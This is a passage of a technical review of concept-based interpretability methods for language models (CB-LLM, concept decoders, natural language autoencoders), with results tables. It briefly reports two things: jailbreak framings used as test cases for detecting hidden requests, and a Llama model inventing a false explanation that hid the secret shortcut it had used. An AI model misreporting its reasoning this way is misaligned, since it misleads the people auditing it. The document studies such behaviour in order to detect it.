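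Sun and colleagues used four datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews and Yelp contains customer reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News has four topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of entry. The classifiers had 208 concepts for SST2, 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with RoBERTa-base as the backbone.

| Classifier | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
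|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama-3 | 92.70 | 95.34 | 89.72 | 98.43 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |

With the correction, the CB-LLM is within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's accuracy on every dataset and slightly ahead on two. Without it, the CB-LLM is 4.5 to 5 points behind on three datasets and 0.9 points behind on DBpedia. So the claim that using concepts doesn't reduce accuracy depends almost entirely on the correction, which uses the class label.

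The third row is a stand-in for C³M and TBMs, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset. With GPT-2 as the backbone, Sun and colleagues' uncorrected version beats it on all four datasets, by 88.69% to 75.18% on SST2, but with RoBERTa it is behind on three of the four. Their statement that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the stand-in therefore holds for GPT-2 but not for RoBERTa.

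With other backbones, the corrected version also stays close to ordinary fine-tuning. With GPT-2, it scores up to 1.9 points lower. With Gemma-2-2B, it is within 0.7 points on three datasets and 2.3 points higher on Yelp, although the ordinarily fine-tuned Gemma scored only 96.29% there, less than the much smaller RoBERTa.

In the last step, which forces most output weights to zero, the uncorrected version of GPT-2 lost between 0.2 and 0.8 points, while the corrected version lost at most 0.02. The smaller loss would be expected if the units for each class had learned to signal the class together, since a few of them would then be enough.

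### What the units respond to

Sun and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the units. Each worker saw a concept's name and the five texts that most activated its unit, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
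| Baseline | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

In a second task, workers compared two explanations of the same prediction, each made up of the five concepts that contributed most to it. They preferred the CB-LLM's explanation in 50% of cases and the baseline's in about 29%.

It is unclear what the baseline was. The main text identifies it as the stand-in for C³M and TBMs, but the appendix describes texts and explanations chosen at random. The appendix's sample question fits random selection better, because one of its two explanations attributes a negative review to "Excellent odor removal" and "Competitive interest rates". If the baseline was random, the ratings show only that the units did better than chance, and they did not do so on SST2. The study was also small, with three workers rating each of the five most strongly activated concepts per dataset, so it provides little evidence about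 the other units.

The texts that activate each unit are more informative. The SST2 unit labeled "Great chemistry between actors" responds to two sentences that praise a pair of actors, but also to one that calls Salma Hayek stunning as Frida. It seems to detect praise for acting in general. The AG News unit labeled "human rights violations and advocacy" responds to a report on a South African white supremacist detained for breaking his parole, and several of its other top texts are about trials and lawyers. Each label is close to what its unit detects, but not quite right.

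Some explanations give the reader almost no information beyond the predicted class. The model classified a DBpedia entry on a composer named Fumagalli as being about an artist. The entry lists his piano works and his composer brothers, but the top five concepts include generic ones such as "The artist's enduring legacy" and "The artist's unique artistic voice".

Interventions give better evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after. Sun and colleagues switched off the Yelp unit for "Overpriced", reasoning that opinions about price vary between people and places. This changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model checked these reviews and found a complaint about price in 2,162 of them, or 79%. For "Unappetizing food", it found the matching complaint in 313 out of 370 reviews, or 85%. In the remaining cases, either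 the checking model missed the complaint or the unit carried information beyond its named concept, which would be leakage.

The lobster review was among those that changed. With "Overpriced" off, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" determined the prediction. So at least one unit still detected praise in a negative review, even though the correction sets the target for such praise to zero during training.

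### Other ways to obtain concepts

Later researchers have tried to improve the labels or avoid them. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hate speech and replies to it, criticises earlier work for mixing concepts that are topics, such as "personal threats", with concepts that are features of language, such as "irony or sarcasm". It instead uses single adjectives, which a language model can more easily judge for a given text.

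*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that the reliability of automatic labels is unknown. A language model can propose an irrelevant concept or mislabel a text without warning. The paper's method estimates the uncertainty of each concept, with a statistical guarantee that does not assume a particular distribution, and uses these estimates during training.

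Ranjbar and colleagues use no concept labels. Their gated concept adapters turn the hidden states at several layers of a model into values for a small number of units. Learned gates filter these values, and the prediction head receives pooled summaries of them. Training uses the task's labels and penalties that discourage several units from carrying the same information. A language model proposes a name for each unit afterwards, based on the unit's typical phrases and texts, so the user again cannot choose the concepts.

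To check whether the head relies on its units, Ranjbar and colleagues remove the units that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. On AG News, their concept model's accuracy was competitive with a CB-LLM's. On GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled with many fine-grained emotions, it did worse than an ordinary RoBERTa, especially on rare emotions.

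A user can also add chosen concepts to an SAE's learned ones when the SAE lacks a needed unit. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that removes the least useful units from an SAE, freezes the rest, and trains a small module of user-specified concepts next to them. The experiments used LLaVA, which answers questions about images, and UnCLIP, which generates images.

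### Generating text needs a second path

Predicting through named concepts is harder for a generator than for a classifier, because a generator must choose among many thousands of tokens at every position instead of a few classes. Ranjbar and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they had a Qwen model fill in a missing verb from its full vocabulary. Removing the most important concept units strongly affected the model's predictions, so the model was using them, but a matched model without concepts ranked the possible words better.

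Sun and colleagues responded by adding a residual channel. In their generator, the backbone's final hidden state goes to two layers in parallel. One has k named units and sets negative values to zero. The other is unsupervised and has u unnamed units. The model concatenates their outputs, and a linear output layer computes a logit for each token from all k + u values. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a hybrid design.

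The danger is that the unnamed units end up doing all the work. If they also contain the topic of the text, the output layer can read it from them and ignore the named unit for that topic. Sun and colleagues therefore train a linear classifier to find the concept in the unnamed units alone, and train the unsupervised layer to defeat that classifier. The full loss has five terms:

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

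- L_c is the concept loss, which is the cross-entropy between the named units and the concept label.
- L_t is the ordinary loss on the next token.
- L_d is the detection loss, which trains the linear classifier to identify the concept from the unnamed units.
- L_e is the average of Σ p log p, where p holds the classifier's probabilities. It trains the unsupervised layer to make these probabilities equal.
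- λR(W) is the sparsity penalty from before, applied to the weights between the named units and the tokens.

Suppose a text is about sport, and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.7 for sport and 0.1 for each of three other topics. Then L_e is −0.94. Its lowest possible value is −1.39, when all four probabilities are 0.25, so training the unsupervised layer pushes the classifier's probabilities towards being equal. Minimising the detection loss has the opposite effect, because that loss is 0.36 when the classifier gives sport 0.7 and 1.39 when it gives every topic 0.25. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

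A linear classifier is a sensible adversary because the output layer is also linear, but it can miss information that a more complex classifier would find. If it fails to predict the topic from the unnamed units, no linear rule it could learn would reveal the topic, but the units may still contain it in another form. The loss removes only information about the listed concepts, so everything else that affects the next token, such as grammar, names and facts, can still pass through the unnamed units.

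The concept lists were very short. In the main experiments, they contained only the datasets' class labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News. Sun and colleagues point out that their embedding scores could supply more concepts for a generator. Madsen and colleagues use tens of thousands of named concepts in Steerling-8B, but they build these in during pretraining.

### Detection, steering and fluency

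The main generation experiments used Llama-3-8B, with up to 100,000 training texts per dataset. Detection is the share of texts for which the correct named unit is the most active. To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens with no prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. "Unopposed" means trained without the losses that remove concepts from the unsupervised layer. The guessing percentages are one divided by the number of classes.

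| Dataset | Named units | Detection | Steering | Steering, unopposed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 96.4% | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp | 2 | 98.6% | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.4% | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Detection was within 0.6 points of a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned only to classify, and was almost the same with and without the extra losses. On DBpedia, the unopposed model detected the right concept in 99.3% of texts, but setting a unit produced the intended kind of text only 21% of the time. A unit can therefore match its label nearly perfectly while the rest of the model makes little use of it, a problem that showed up only in the steering test.

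Sun and colleagues describe the unopposed results as close to random. This description fits SST2, but on AG News the unopposed model reached 52%, where random guessing would give 25%. The extra losses still made a large difference on every dataset.

The generated text was somewhat less fluent than that of a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the same data. Sun and colleagues measured fluency as the perplexity that the original Llama-3-8B assigns to the text, where lower is better.

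| Perplexity of generated text | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| CB-LLM, unopposed | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

They consider these differences small, because text that is not fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. But on Yelp, the CB-LLM's perplexity is nearly twice the fine-tuned model's, a difference of 0.68 nats per token. Across Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the CB-LLM had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons. These perplexities were measured on text that the models wrote themselves, so the differences are not a loss gap, and a model can lower its perplexity by writing predictable text.

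Steering also worked on the other two models, with success rates of 86% to 93% for Llama-2-13B and 62% to 85% for Mistral-7B. The lowest rate, 62%, was for AG News.

The most practical example is a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The first pair identified toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy on the test set, and setting the second pair had the intended effect 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a user with access to the units can also make the chatbot produce harmful replies.

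### Whether Sun and colleagues used LoRA

In the formula in step 4, training a classifier adjusts all of the backbone's weights θ₁, with no low-rank restriction. The formulas for the generators also include θ₁, but the released generator was probably trained through LoRA, because its weights are in a folder named "from_pretained_llama3_lora_cbm" in the Hugging Face repository *cbllm-generation*. The folder name does not include a rank.

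LoRA would apply only to the Llama backbone. The concept layer and the unsupervised layer are new, so they have no pretrained weights to preserve. The model's output layer also changes, because it now takes k + u values as input. Building a CB-LLM generator therefore changes the base model more than adding the adapters that Chen and colleagues trained for SAEs.

The training targets also differ. Chen and colleagues train their adapters to reproduce the base model's predictions, while the token loss in a CB-LLM trains it to predict the actual text of a particular dataset. No term in the CB-LLM's loss keeps it close to the base model, and Sun and colleagues compare it with a fine-tuned Llama rather than the original.

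### Adding named concepts through LoRA

Few other published studies seem to have used LoRA to add a supervised concept module to an open-weight text generator. The most fully documented is *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026), which extends the CB-LLM approach from one attribute at a time to several at once. Bing and Shao found that an apparently natural way of setting the concepts fails completely.

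The main dataset contains 65,000 training reviews labeled for sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, and the labels can combine in 40 ways. The base models range from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion). All the adapters have rank 8 and an α of 16, and in the Llama version they are applied to the attention matrices, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 1B cbctg prior*, the page for the released weights.

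The concept module consists of an encoder and an injector. The encoder reads a review and produces 32 numbers for each attribute, from which a small classifier predicts the attribute's value. The injector turns all 128 numbers, called the concept code, into changes to the hidden state at every layer of the generator. During training, the model encodes a review and learns to reproduce it. The losses cover predictions of the next token and the attribute labels, and a further term keeps the codes for different attributes from overlapping.

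This arrangement is looser than a strict bottleneck. The generator still processes the preceding tokens through its ordinary layers, so much of the prediction doesn't depend on the code. Each attribute also takes up 32 numbers, so a person can't read or set it as a single unit.

To request a positive review in the past tense, a user needs a code, but there is no review to encode yet. The obvious method is to search for a code z that makes the classifiers predict the requested values c*:

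z* = argmin Σₐ CE(Wₐzₐ, cₐ*)

where a runs over the attributes and Wₐ is the classifier for attribute a. This search does satisfy the classifiers. But the generated text matched the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time on combinations from the training data, when guessing gives 42.5%. Much of it was repetitive or unrelated to restaurants.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier decides whether a review is positive from a single number, and that real positive reviews have values near 1. The classifier's loss is 0.31 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, so the search keeps raising the number. The classifier becomes more certain, but the injector receives a value that did not occur in its training. Bing and Shao found that the search's codes lay three to seven times further from the training codes than working codes did. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the injector's change was 85 times as large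 as the hidden state.

Their solution is to train a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes, and to use that prediction as the code. The table gives the percentage of attributes that came out as requested, for combinations that were absent from the training data.

| Base model | Search | Code from one real review | Average code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 48.5 | 49.5 | 55.9 |
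| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 62.0 | 60.5 |

Penalising codes far from the training data also improved the search, but the search still scored at least 7 points below the average code on combinations seen in training.

The average code works better than the code from one real review in two of the three cases because each review's code also contains details specific to that review. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, codes for reviews with the same attributes had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.33 for the average codes of different attribute combinations. By this measure, the code contains more information about the individual review than about the named attributes.

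The method is no more accurate than controlling the text without a concept layer. On the same GPT-2 model, it reached 59.5% on unseen combinations, while the best earlier method, Meta-CTRL, reached 65.8%. When Bing and Shao used Llama-3-8B and controlled only the sentiment of Yelp reviews, steering succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 95% for a CB-LLM. Their main experiments measure control and fluency on reviews, but not how well the model retains its capabilities.

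*Conceptizer* (2026) adds a LoRA adapter to a base model and trains it with three losses on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The ordinary next-token loss applies at every position. At selected positions, a concept loss compares the model's distribution over concepts with a target distribution. At all other positions, a retention loss penalises the KL divergence between the adapted model's predictions and the base model's.

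The concept loss depends on the ratio of the target probability to the model's probability. If the target probability of "animal" is 0.6 and the model's is 0.3, the ratio is 2, and training raises the probability of the tokens that belong to "animal". The concept loss and the next-token loss are each averaged over their own positions, so concept targets still influence training when they are rare. If λ, the weight of the concept loss, is 1 and there are 50 concept targets among 1,000 positions, each target counts 20 times as much as an ordinary next-token term.

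This combines supervised concepts with the KL objective that Chen and colleagues used for SAEs. Here the KL objective applies only at positions without a concept target, which leaves the model free to change where it is learning concepts. The three losses teach the model to favour tokens that fit a concept, but none of them forces the prediction to pass through named units, so they don't give a person a concept layer to inspect or set.

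## The case for keeping the original weights

Some researchers want to make a model interpretable without retraining it. Retraining can put existing applications at risk and weaken the evidence about how the original model works. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that fine-tuning a model to explain its own hidden states may change the representations researchers want to study.

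Bidusa and Markovitch keep only some of the original weights, because they retrain the layers after their concept layer. Others leave the model unchanged and train a separate network to identify concepts in its hidden states. This preserves the model's behaviour exactly, but the model doesn't have to use those concepts to compute its answers.

### A concept layer with no trained weights

Bidusa and Markovitch split a model f into a first part g and a second part s, so that f(t) = s(g(t)) for a text t. To find the direction for a concept c, they run a text about it, such as its name or definition, through the first part and divide the result by its length:

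ĉ = g(τ(c)) / ‖g(τ(c))‖

where τ(c) is the text about the concept. The directions form the rows of a matrix M. Multiplying a hidden state x by M gives one number per concept, and dividing that number by ‖x‖ gives the cosine similarity between the input and the concept. The pseudo-inverse M⁺ turns the numbers back into a hidden state for the second part:

f_C(t) = s′(M⁺M g(t))

where s′ is the second part after retraining.

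Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2, 2) and there are two concepts, "food" with direction (1, 0, 0) and "economy" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The concept values are the dot products of the hidden state with these directions, 1 and 2.2. The pseudo-inverse turns them into (1, 2, 0), the closest vector to the original that the two directions can form, so the layer discards the third entry. If a user halves the "economy" value to 1.1, the later layers receive (1, 0.625, 0), while the "food" value stays at 1.

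This design has no residual channel, because the later layers receive only what the concept values determine. But M⁺M depends on the space the directions span, not on the individual directions. In the example, any two independent directions with a third entry of zero would also give (1, 2, 0) and the same prediction, so high accuracy can't show that the labels are right.

### Choosing concepts from Wikipedia

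Bidusa and Markovitch choose the concepts by searching an ontology (a hierarchy of concepts) to avoid relying on experts or another language model. They use Wikipedia's category graph as the ontology.

For each category, the search computes the variance of ĉ · g(t) over a set of texts. A high variance means the concept separates the texts well. A subcategory's gain is its variance minus its parent's, and only subcategories with a gain above a threshold are eligible. The search repeatedly picks the category whose eligible subcategories have the highest average gain and adds those subcategories to the list. When no eligible subcategories remain, it lowers the threshold and continues until the list has 100 concepts.

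For example, suppose "Sports" has a variance of 0.010, and its subcategories "Sports events", "Sports venues" and "Sports journalism" have variances of 0.016, 0.014 and 0.009. With a threshold of 0.002, the first two are eligible, and their average gain is 0.005.

A concept can separate texts well without helping a person understand a decision, and Bidusa and Markovitch did not ask people to judge the concepts. The list for Yelp reviews includes "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Economy", but also "Potato museums" and "Germanic religion", and it has nothing for service or staff. The list for AG News includes both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", whose directions are probably almost identical. Bidusa and Markovitch acknowledge that correlated concepts can make M ill-conditioned. Changing one of two near-duplicates while holding the other fixed can then greatly change the hidden state.

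### The later layers do change

The experiments used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a text into a single vector and does not generate text. It has six layers and 384-dimensional hidden states. Bidusa and Markovitch inserted a concept layer before the last layer and, in some versions, another before the fifth. With 100 concepts, a concept layer keeps at most 100 of the 384 dimensions.

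To compensate for this loss, a step called welding retrains everything after the concept layer to match the base model's hidden states at each later stage. The layers before the concept layer stay frozen because changing them would make the concept directions outdated. Welding took 15 passes through the training text. For the general-purpose versions, each pass took about 22 minutes on one GPU.

Bidusa and Markovitch report no results without welding, so it is unclear how much the model depends on it. A low-rank adapter on the later layers might serve the same purpose and leave the base weights recoverable, but they did not try this.

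A small "original" classifier was then trained on the base model's vectors and reused, while a small "new" one was trained on the adapted model's vectors. The table shows percentages for one concept layer with general-purpose concepts.

| Measure | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, accuracy | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| New classifier, accuracy | 91.78 | 90.44 | 98.39 |
| New classifier, agreement with base | 95.57 | 94.28 | 98.86 |
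| Original classifier, accuracy | 90.91 | 87.66 | 98.06 |
| Original classifier, agreement with base | 95.92 | 91.51 | 98.91 |

For an existing application, the relevant test is reusing the original classifier. On Yelp, this lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and changed 8.5% of the predictions. A version with concepts chosen for Yelp lost only 1.3 points, but its welding also used Yelp's training texts, so the concepts may not be the reason for the smaller drop.

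Bidusa and Markovitch emphasise that the most accurate model on each dataset had a concept layer. But they tried four versions per dataset, and the best led the base model by only 0.14 to 0.33 points, which could be chance.

Their evidence on interventions is thinner. They reduced the "Economy" value in a Yelp model and showed three reviews whose classification changed from negative to positive. One praised the waiter and the salad but complained about spending $60 on a dinner of a burger, fries and water. Three selected examples can't show how often the intervention changes a prediction for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues at least counted how many of the reviews whose classification changed in their own test contained a complaint about price.

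### Training a separate reader

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce trained an encoder and a decoder to read the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without changing the model's weights. The encoder turns these states into a short list of active concepts, and the decoder uses the list to predict text or answer questions. Only the decoder, a second copy of Llama, has a LoRA adapter.

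Each training step works as follows.

1. Take 48 tokens of web text and cut them into three pieces of 16.
2. Run the first two pieces through the original Llama and save the hidden states for the second piece at layer 15.
3. At each of those 16 positions, score 32,768 concepts, keep the 16 highest scores, and turn them back into a vector: x′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc x + b_enc).
4. Give these vectors to the decoder and have it predict the third piece, one token at a time.
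5. Update the encoder and the adapter to reduce the prediction loss.

The decoder receives at most 256 active concept values, 16 at each of 16 positions, and the part of the third piece of text that it has already processed. It doesn't receive the first two pieces or the original hidden states, so training pushes the encoder to pass on useful information without any labelled concepts. Huang and colleagues also tried training on KL divergence from Llama's own predictions, but the concepts' interpretability scores stopped improving sooner.

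After this training, the researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about Llama. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

### Keeping concepts active and readable

As in large SAEs, many concepts stopped firing during training. Nearly a third were dead after a run of 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to revive them:

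L_aux = −(ε / k_aux) Σ W_enc,i · x

The sum covers the k_aux = 500 concepts that best match the hidden state x, chosen from those that haven't fired in the last million tokens. Reducing this loss moves each of their directions slightly towards x, which makes them more likely to reach the top 16 when a similar hidden state occurs. The strength ε is only 0.0001, but the loss kept more than 90% of the concepts active.

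Huang and colleagues measured readability with the same kind of test as Braun and colleagues, in which a model predicts a concept's activity from a written description and the interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. When the auxiliary loss was used, the score rose with more training data but began to level off after about 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active units overtook the new encoder once training passed 36 million tokens. The claim that the method scales well therefore holds only up to a point, at least for readability.

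Changing the rank of the decoder's LoRA adapter had no clear effect on interpretability in runs of 18 million tokens. More active concepts may have slightly improved the automatic scores, but they also give human readers more values to inspect. With 64 active concepts per token instead of 16, even a 16-token passage could have 1,024 active values.

### What the decoder could detect

The researchers trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. They tested it on age and gender, which they had left out of those questions. With at least 36 million tokens of earlier training, the decoder was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar reader that receives the full hidden states. A version with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together was important.

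The active concepts weren't always easy to connect to the answer. In one conversation where the right answer was "male", the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would normally refuse to give. They gave the decoder the hidden states from the prompt and checked whether it mentioned the harmful request. When the request was placed in a story about a dream, the decoder mentioned it in 50% of cases, and every other method did so in fewer than 30%. Another jailbreak split the request among three characters in a game. In that test, removing the concept bottleneck at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate, because the short list of concepts had left out information that the hidden states contained.

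Using 32 active concepts instead of 16 at test time improved detection, but using 64 sometimes worsened it because the decoder had not been trained with so many. For every method, the researchers chose the best of three question wordings for each jailbreak, so these detection rates may be higher than an auditor would get with a new question.

In another test, Llama had to give a very large prime number, and the prompt supplied the answer as a secret shortcut. When asked how it had found the answer, Llama tended to invent a mathematical trick. Methods that read its hidden states revealed the shortcut much more often. The new decoder was the most accurate with its bottleneck removed, which again left no short list of concepts to inspect. LatentQA was a close second.

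### Readers that write descriptions

Pepper and colleagues use a much smaller adapter and leave every weight of the language model unchanged. They put a vector x into a prompt that asks for its meaning, after applying

f(x) = αx + b

where α is one number and b is a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 4,097 trained values. The training data are vectors that already have labels, such as SAE directions.

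The vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Because b is the same for every input, much of this improvement must come from learning what labels usually look like. In a better test, a model writes texts that fit a label, and researchers count how many of them activate the SAE unit. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the adapter's labels scored 70%, while labels of the kind it was trained on scored 50%. But the adapter had six different attempts per unit. When the researchers made the comparison fairer by giving each original label five paraphrases, the original labels' score rose to 60%, reducing the adapter's lead to about 10 points.

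On the 8-billion-parameter model, a rank-4 LoRA reader scored 62.3% on SAE labels and 81.6% on identifying topics. The method that left the reader's weights unchanged scored 59.2% and 82.9%. Changing the weights therefore brought little benefit.

The adapter could also find unstated steps in an answer. When asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. On 91% of 500 such questions, at least one of the adapter's descriptions, across all layers and positions, contained the missing name, compared with 56% without training. Even on questions where both the trained and untrained versions found the name, only about 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained it, so an auditor who didn't already know the name would find it hard to pick out.

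Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the list of concepts with a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. A verbalizer turns a hidden state x into a text z, and a reconstructor R tries to recover x from that text. Both learn to reduce

‖x − R(z)‖²

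The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction. This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

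The reconstructor recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states from these descriptions. The descriptions also helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated answers.

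The descriptions still contained many false statements about the input text, and these did not become less frequent during training. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each hidden state needs about 500 tokens of description. But the autoencoders may not have to be trained from scratch for every new version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused them on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

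### Does the model use what the reader reports?

A separate reader works on copies of the hidden states, so it does not change the original model's answers. Keeping the original weights is not enough to guarantee this, because inserting five SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B made its predictions useless even though every weight stayed the same.

Switching off a concept in a separate reader changes only the reader's answer, whereas switching off a concept in an inserted concept layer can change the model's prediction, and researchers can measure that effect.

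The difference matters in one of Huang and colleagues' own examples. Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, the description of a highly active concept also included legal contexts. They treat this as corroboration but acknowledge that they can't directly test why Llama refused. Since nearly all the requests described crimes, legal concepts would probably be active whatever caused the refusal.

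The evidence is stronger for Llama's mistake of treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date concepts were among the most active in more than 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected the mistake. That intervention on the original model provides the causal evidence, and the decoder's output is consistent with it.

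Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related objection to Anthropic's method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state. The description could still be wrong about what the state does in the model.

An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports this objection. It used the reconstructor from one publicly released autoencoder to test which of two descriptions better fitted a hidden state. This method identified the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the alternative came from another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative differed by a single false claim. The second result is not clearly better than guessing, since it rests on 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points.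 The false claims were all about the conversation, where the truth is easy to check, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions.

Better training may make descriptions of hidden states more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training on preferences between descriptions. But a description can be accurate about the information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer.

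Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this problem by intervening on the original model. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of one hidden state suggested that the second line would end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's hidden state. With a strong enough change, the line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

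In another test, Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions said even numbers would be rewarded. It usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say even numbers were penalised and applied the difference in the same way, which made odd answers more common. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the hidden state affects the choice but argue that it could equally represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

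## Does the adapted model keep its capabilities?

An adapted model can lose abilities because its concept layer discards information that later layers need, or because training overwrites weights that held knowledge and skills. A larger concept layer or a residual channel addresses the first loss by letting more information through. A shorter or more restrained training run addresses the second by changing less of what the base model learned. A single score for the finished model combines both losses, so a developer who has only that score can't know which remedy to try.

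### Three conditions for a fair test

To separate the losses, a tester needs scores on the same tasks from three models:

1. the base model
2. the adapted model with its concept layer in place
3. the adapted model with its adapter on and its concept layer removed

The total loss in performance for a user is the gap between the base model and the adapted model with its concept layer. Removing the layer but keeping the adapter shows roughly how much of that loss comes from the changed weights. For example, when Chen and colleagues adapted Gemma-2-9B, its MMLU score was 4.3 points below the base model's with the concept layer (an SAE) in place and 1.2 points below with it removed. The weight update therefore seems to account for about 1.2 points of the loss and the SAE for the other 3.1.

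This split is only approximate, because the adapter learns to correct the concept layer's distortions. If the layer makes some value 10% too small, the adapter may learn to raise it by 11%. Removing the layer but keeping the adapter then makes the value 11% too large. The model may score worse as a result, even though training has erased none of its knowledge. A fourth score, from the base model with the concept layer but no adapter, shows how much of the layer's damage the adapter repairs.

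| Study | Base model | Adapted, layer in place | Adapted, layer removed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | general knowledge, common sense, misconceptions |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | no | yes | mathematics and science |
| Bidusa and Markovitch | yes | yes | no | text classification |
| Sun and colleagues (generators) | no | yes | no | detecting and steering topic or sentiment, fluency |

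Only Chen and colleagues cover all three conditions, and they also report the fourth score. Sun and colleagues compare their generators with a Llama fine-tuned on the same data. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, but it misses any capabilities that both models lost during training. A tester also can't remove the concept layer from one of these generators, because the new output layer takes the concept units as its input. Steerling-8B has no earlier base model, so its developers can compare it only with other models of similar size and training.

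### How much ordinary LoRA forgets

Researchers who add concept layers have rarely measured whether training overwrites the model's existing capabilities, so most of the evidence comes from LoRA training without a concept layer. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Their adapters covered all attention and MLP matrices, with α set to twice the rank.

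In each subject, they trained on two kinds of data. One was up to 20 billion tokens of plain text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. The other was a set of questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, which they repeated up to 16 times.

They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. In WinoGrande, the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Random guessing would give an average of about 33% on these three.

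In the table, each cell gives the percentage on the new task, followed by the average on the three general tests. The plain-text results are for 20 billion tokens, and the question-and-answer results are for four passes through the data.

| Training | Code, text | Code, Q&A | Maths, text | Maths, Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
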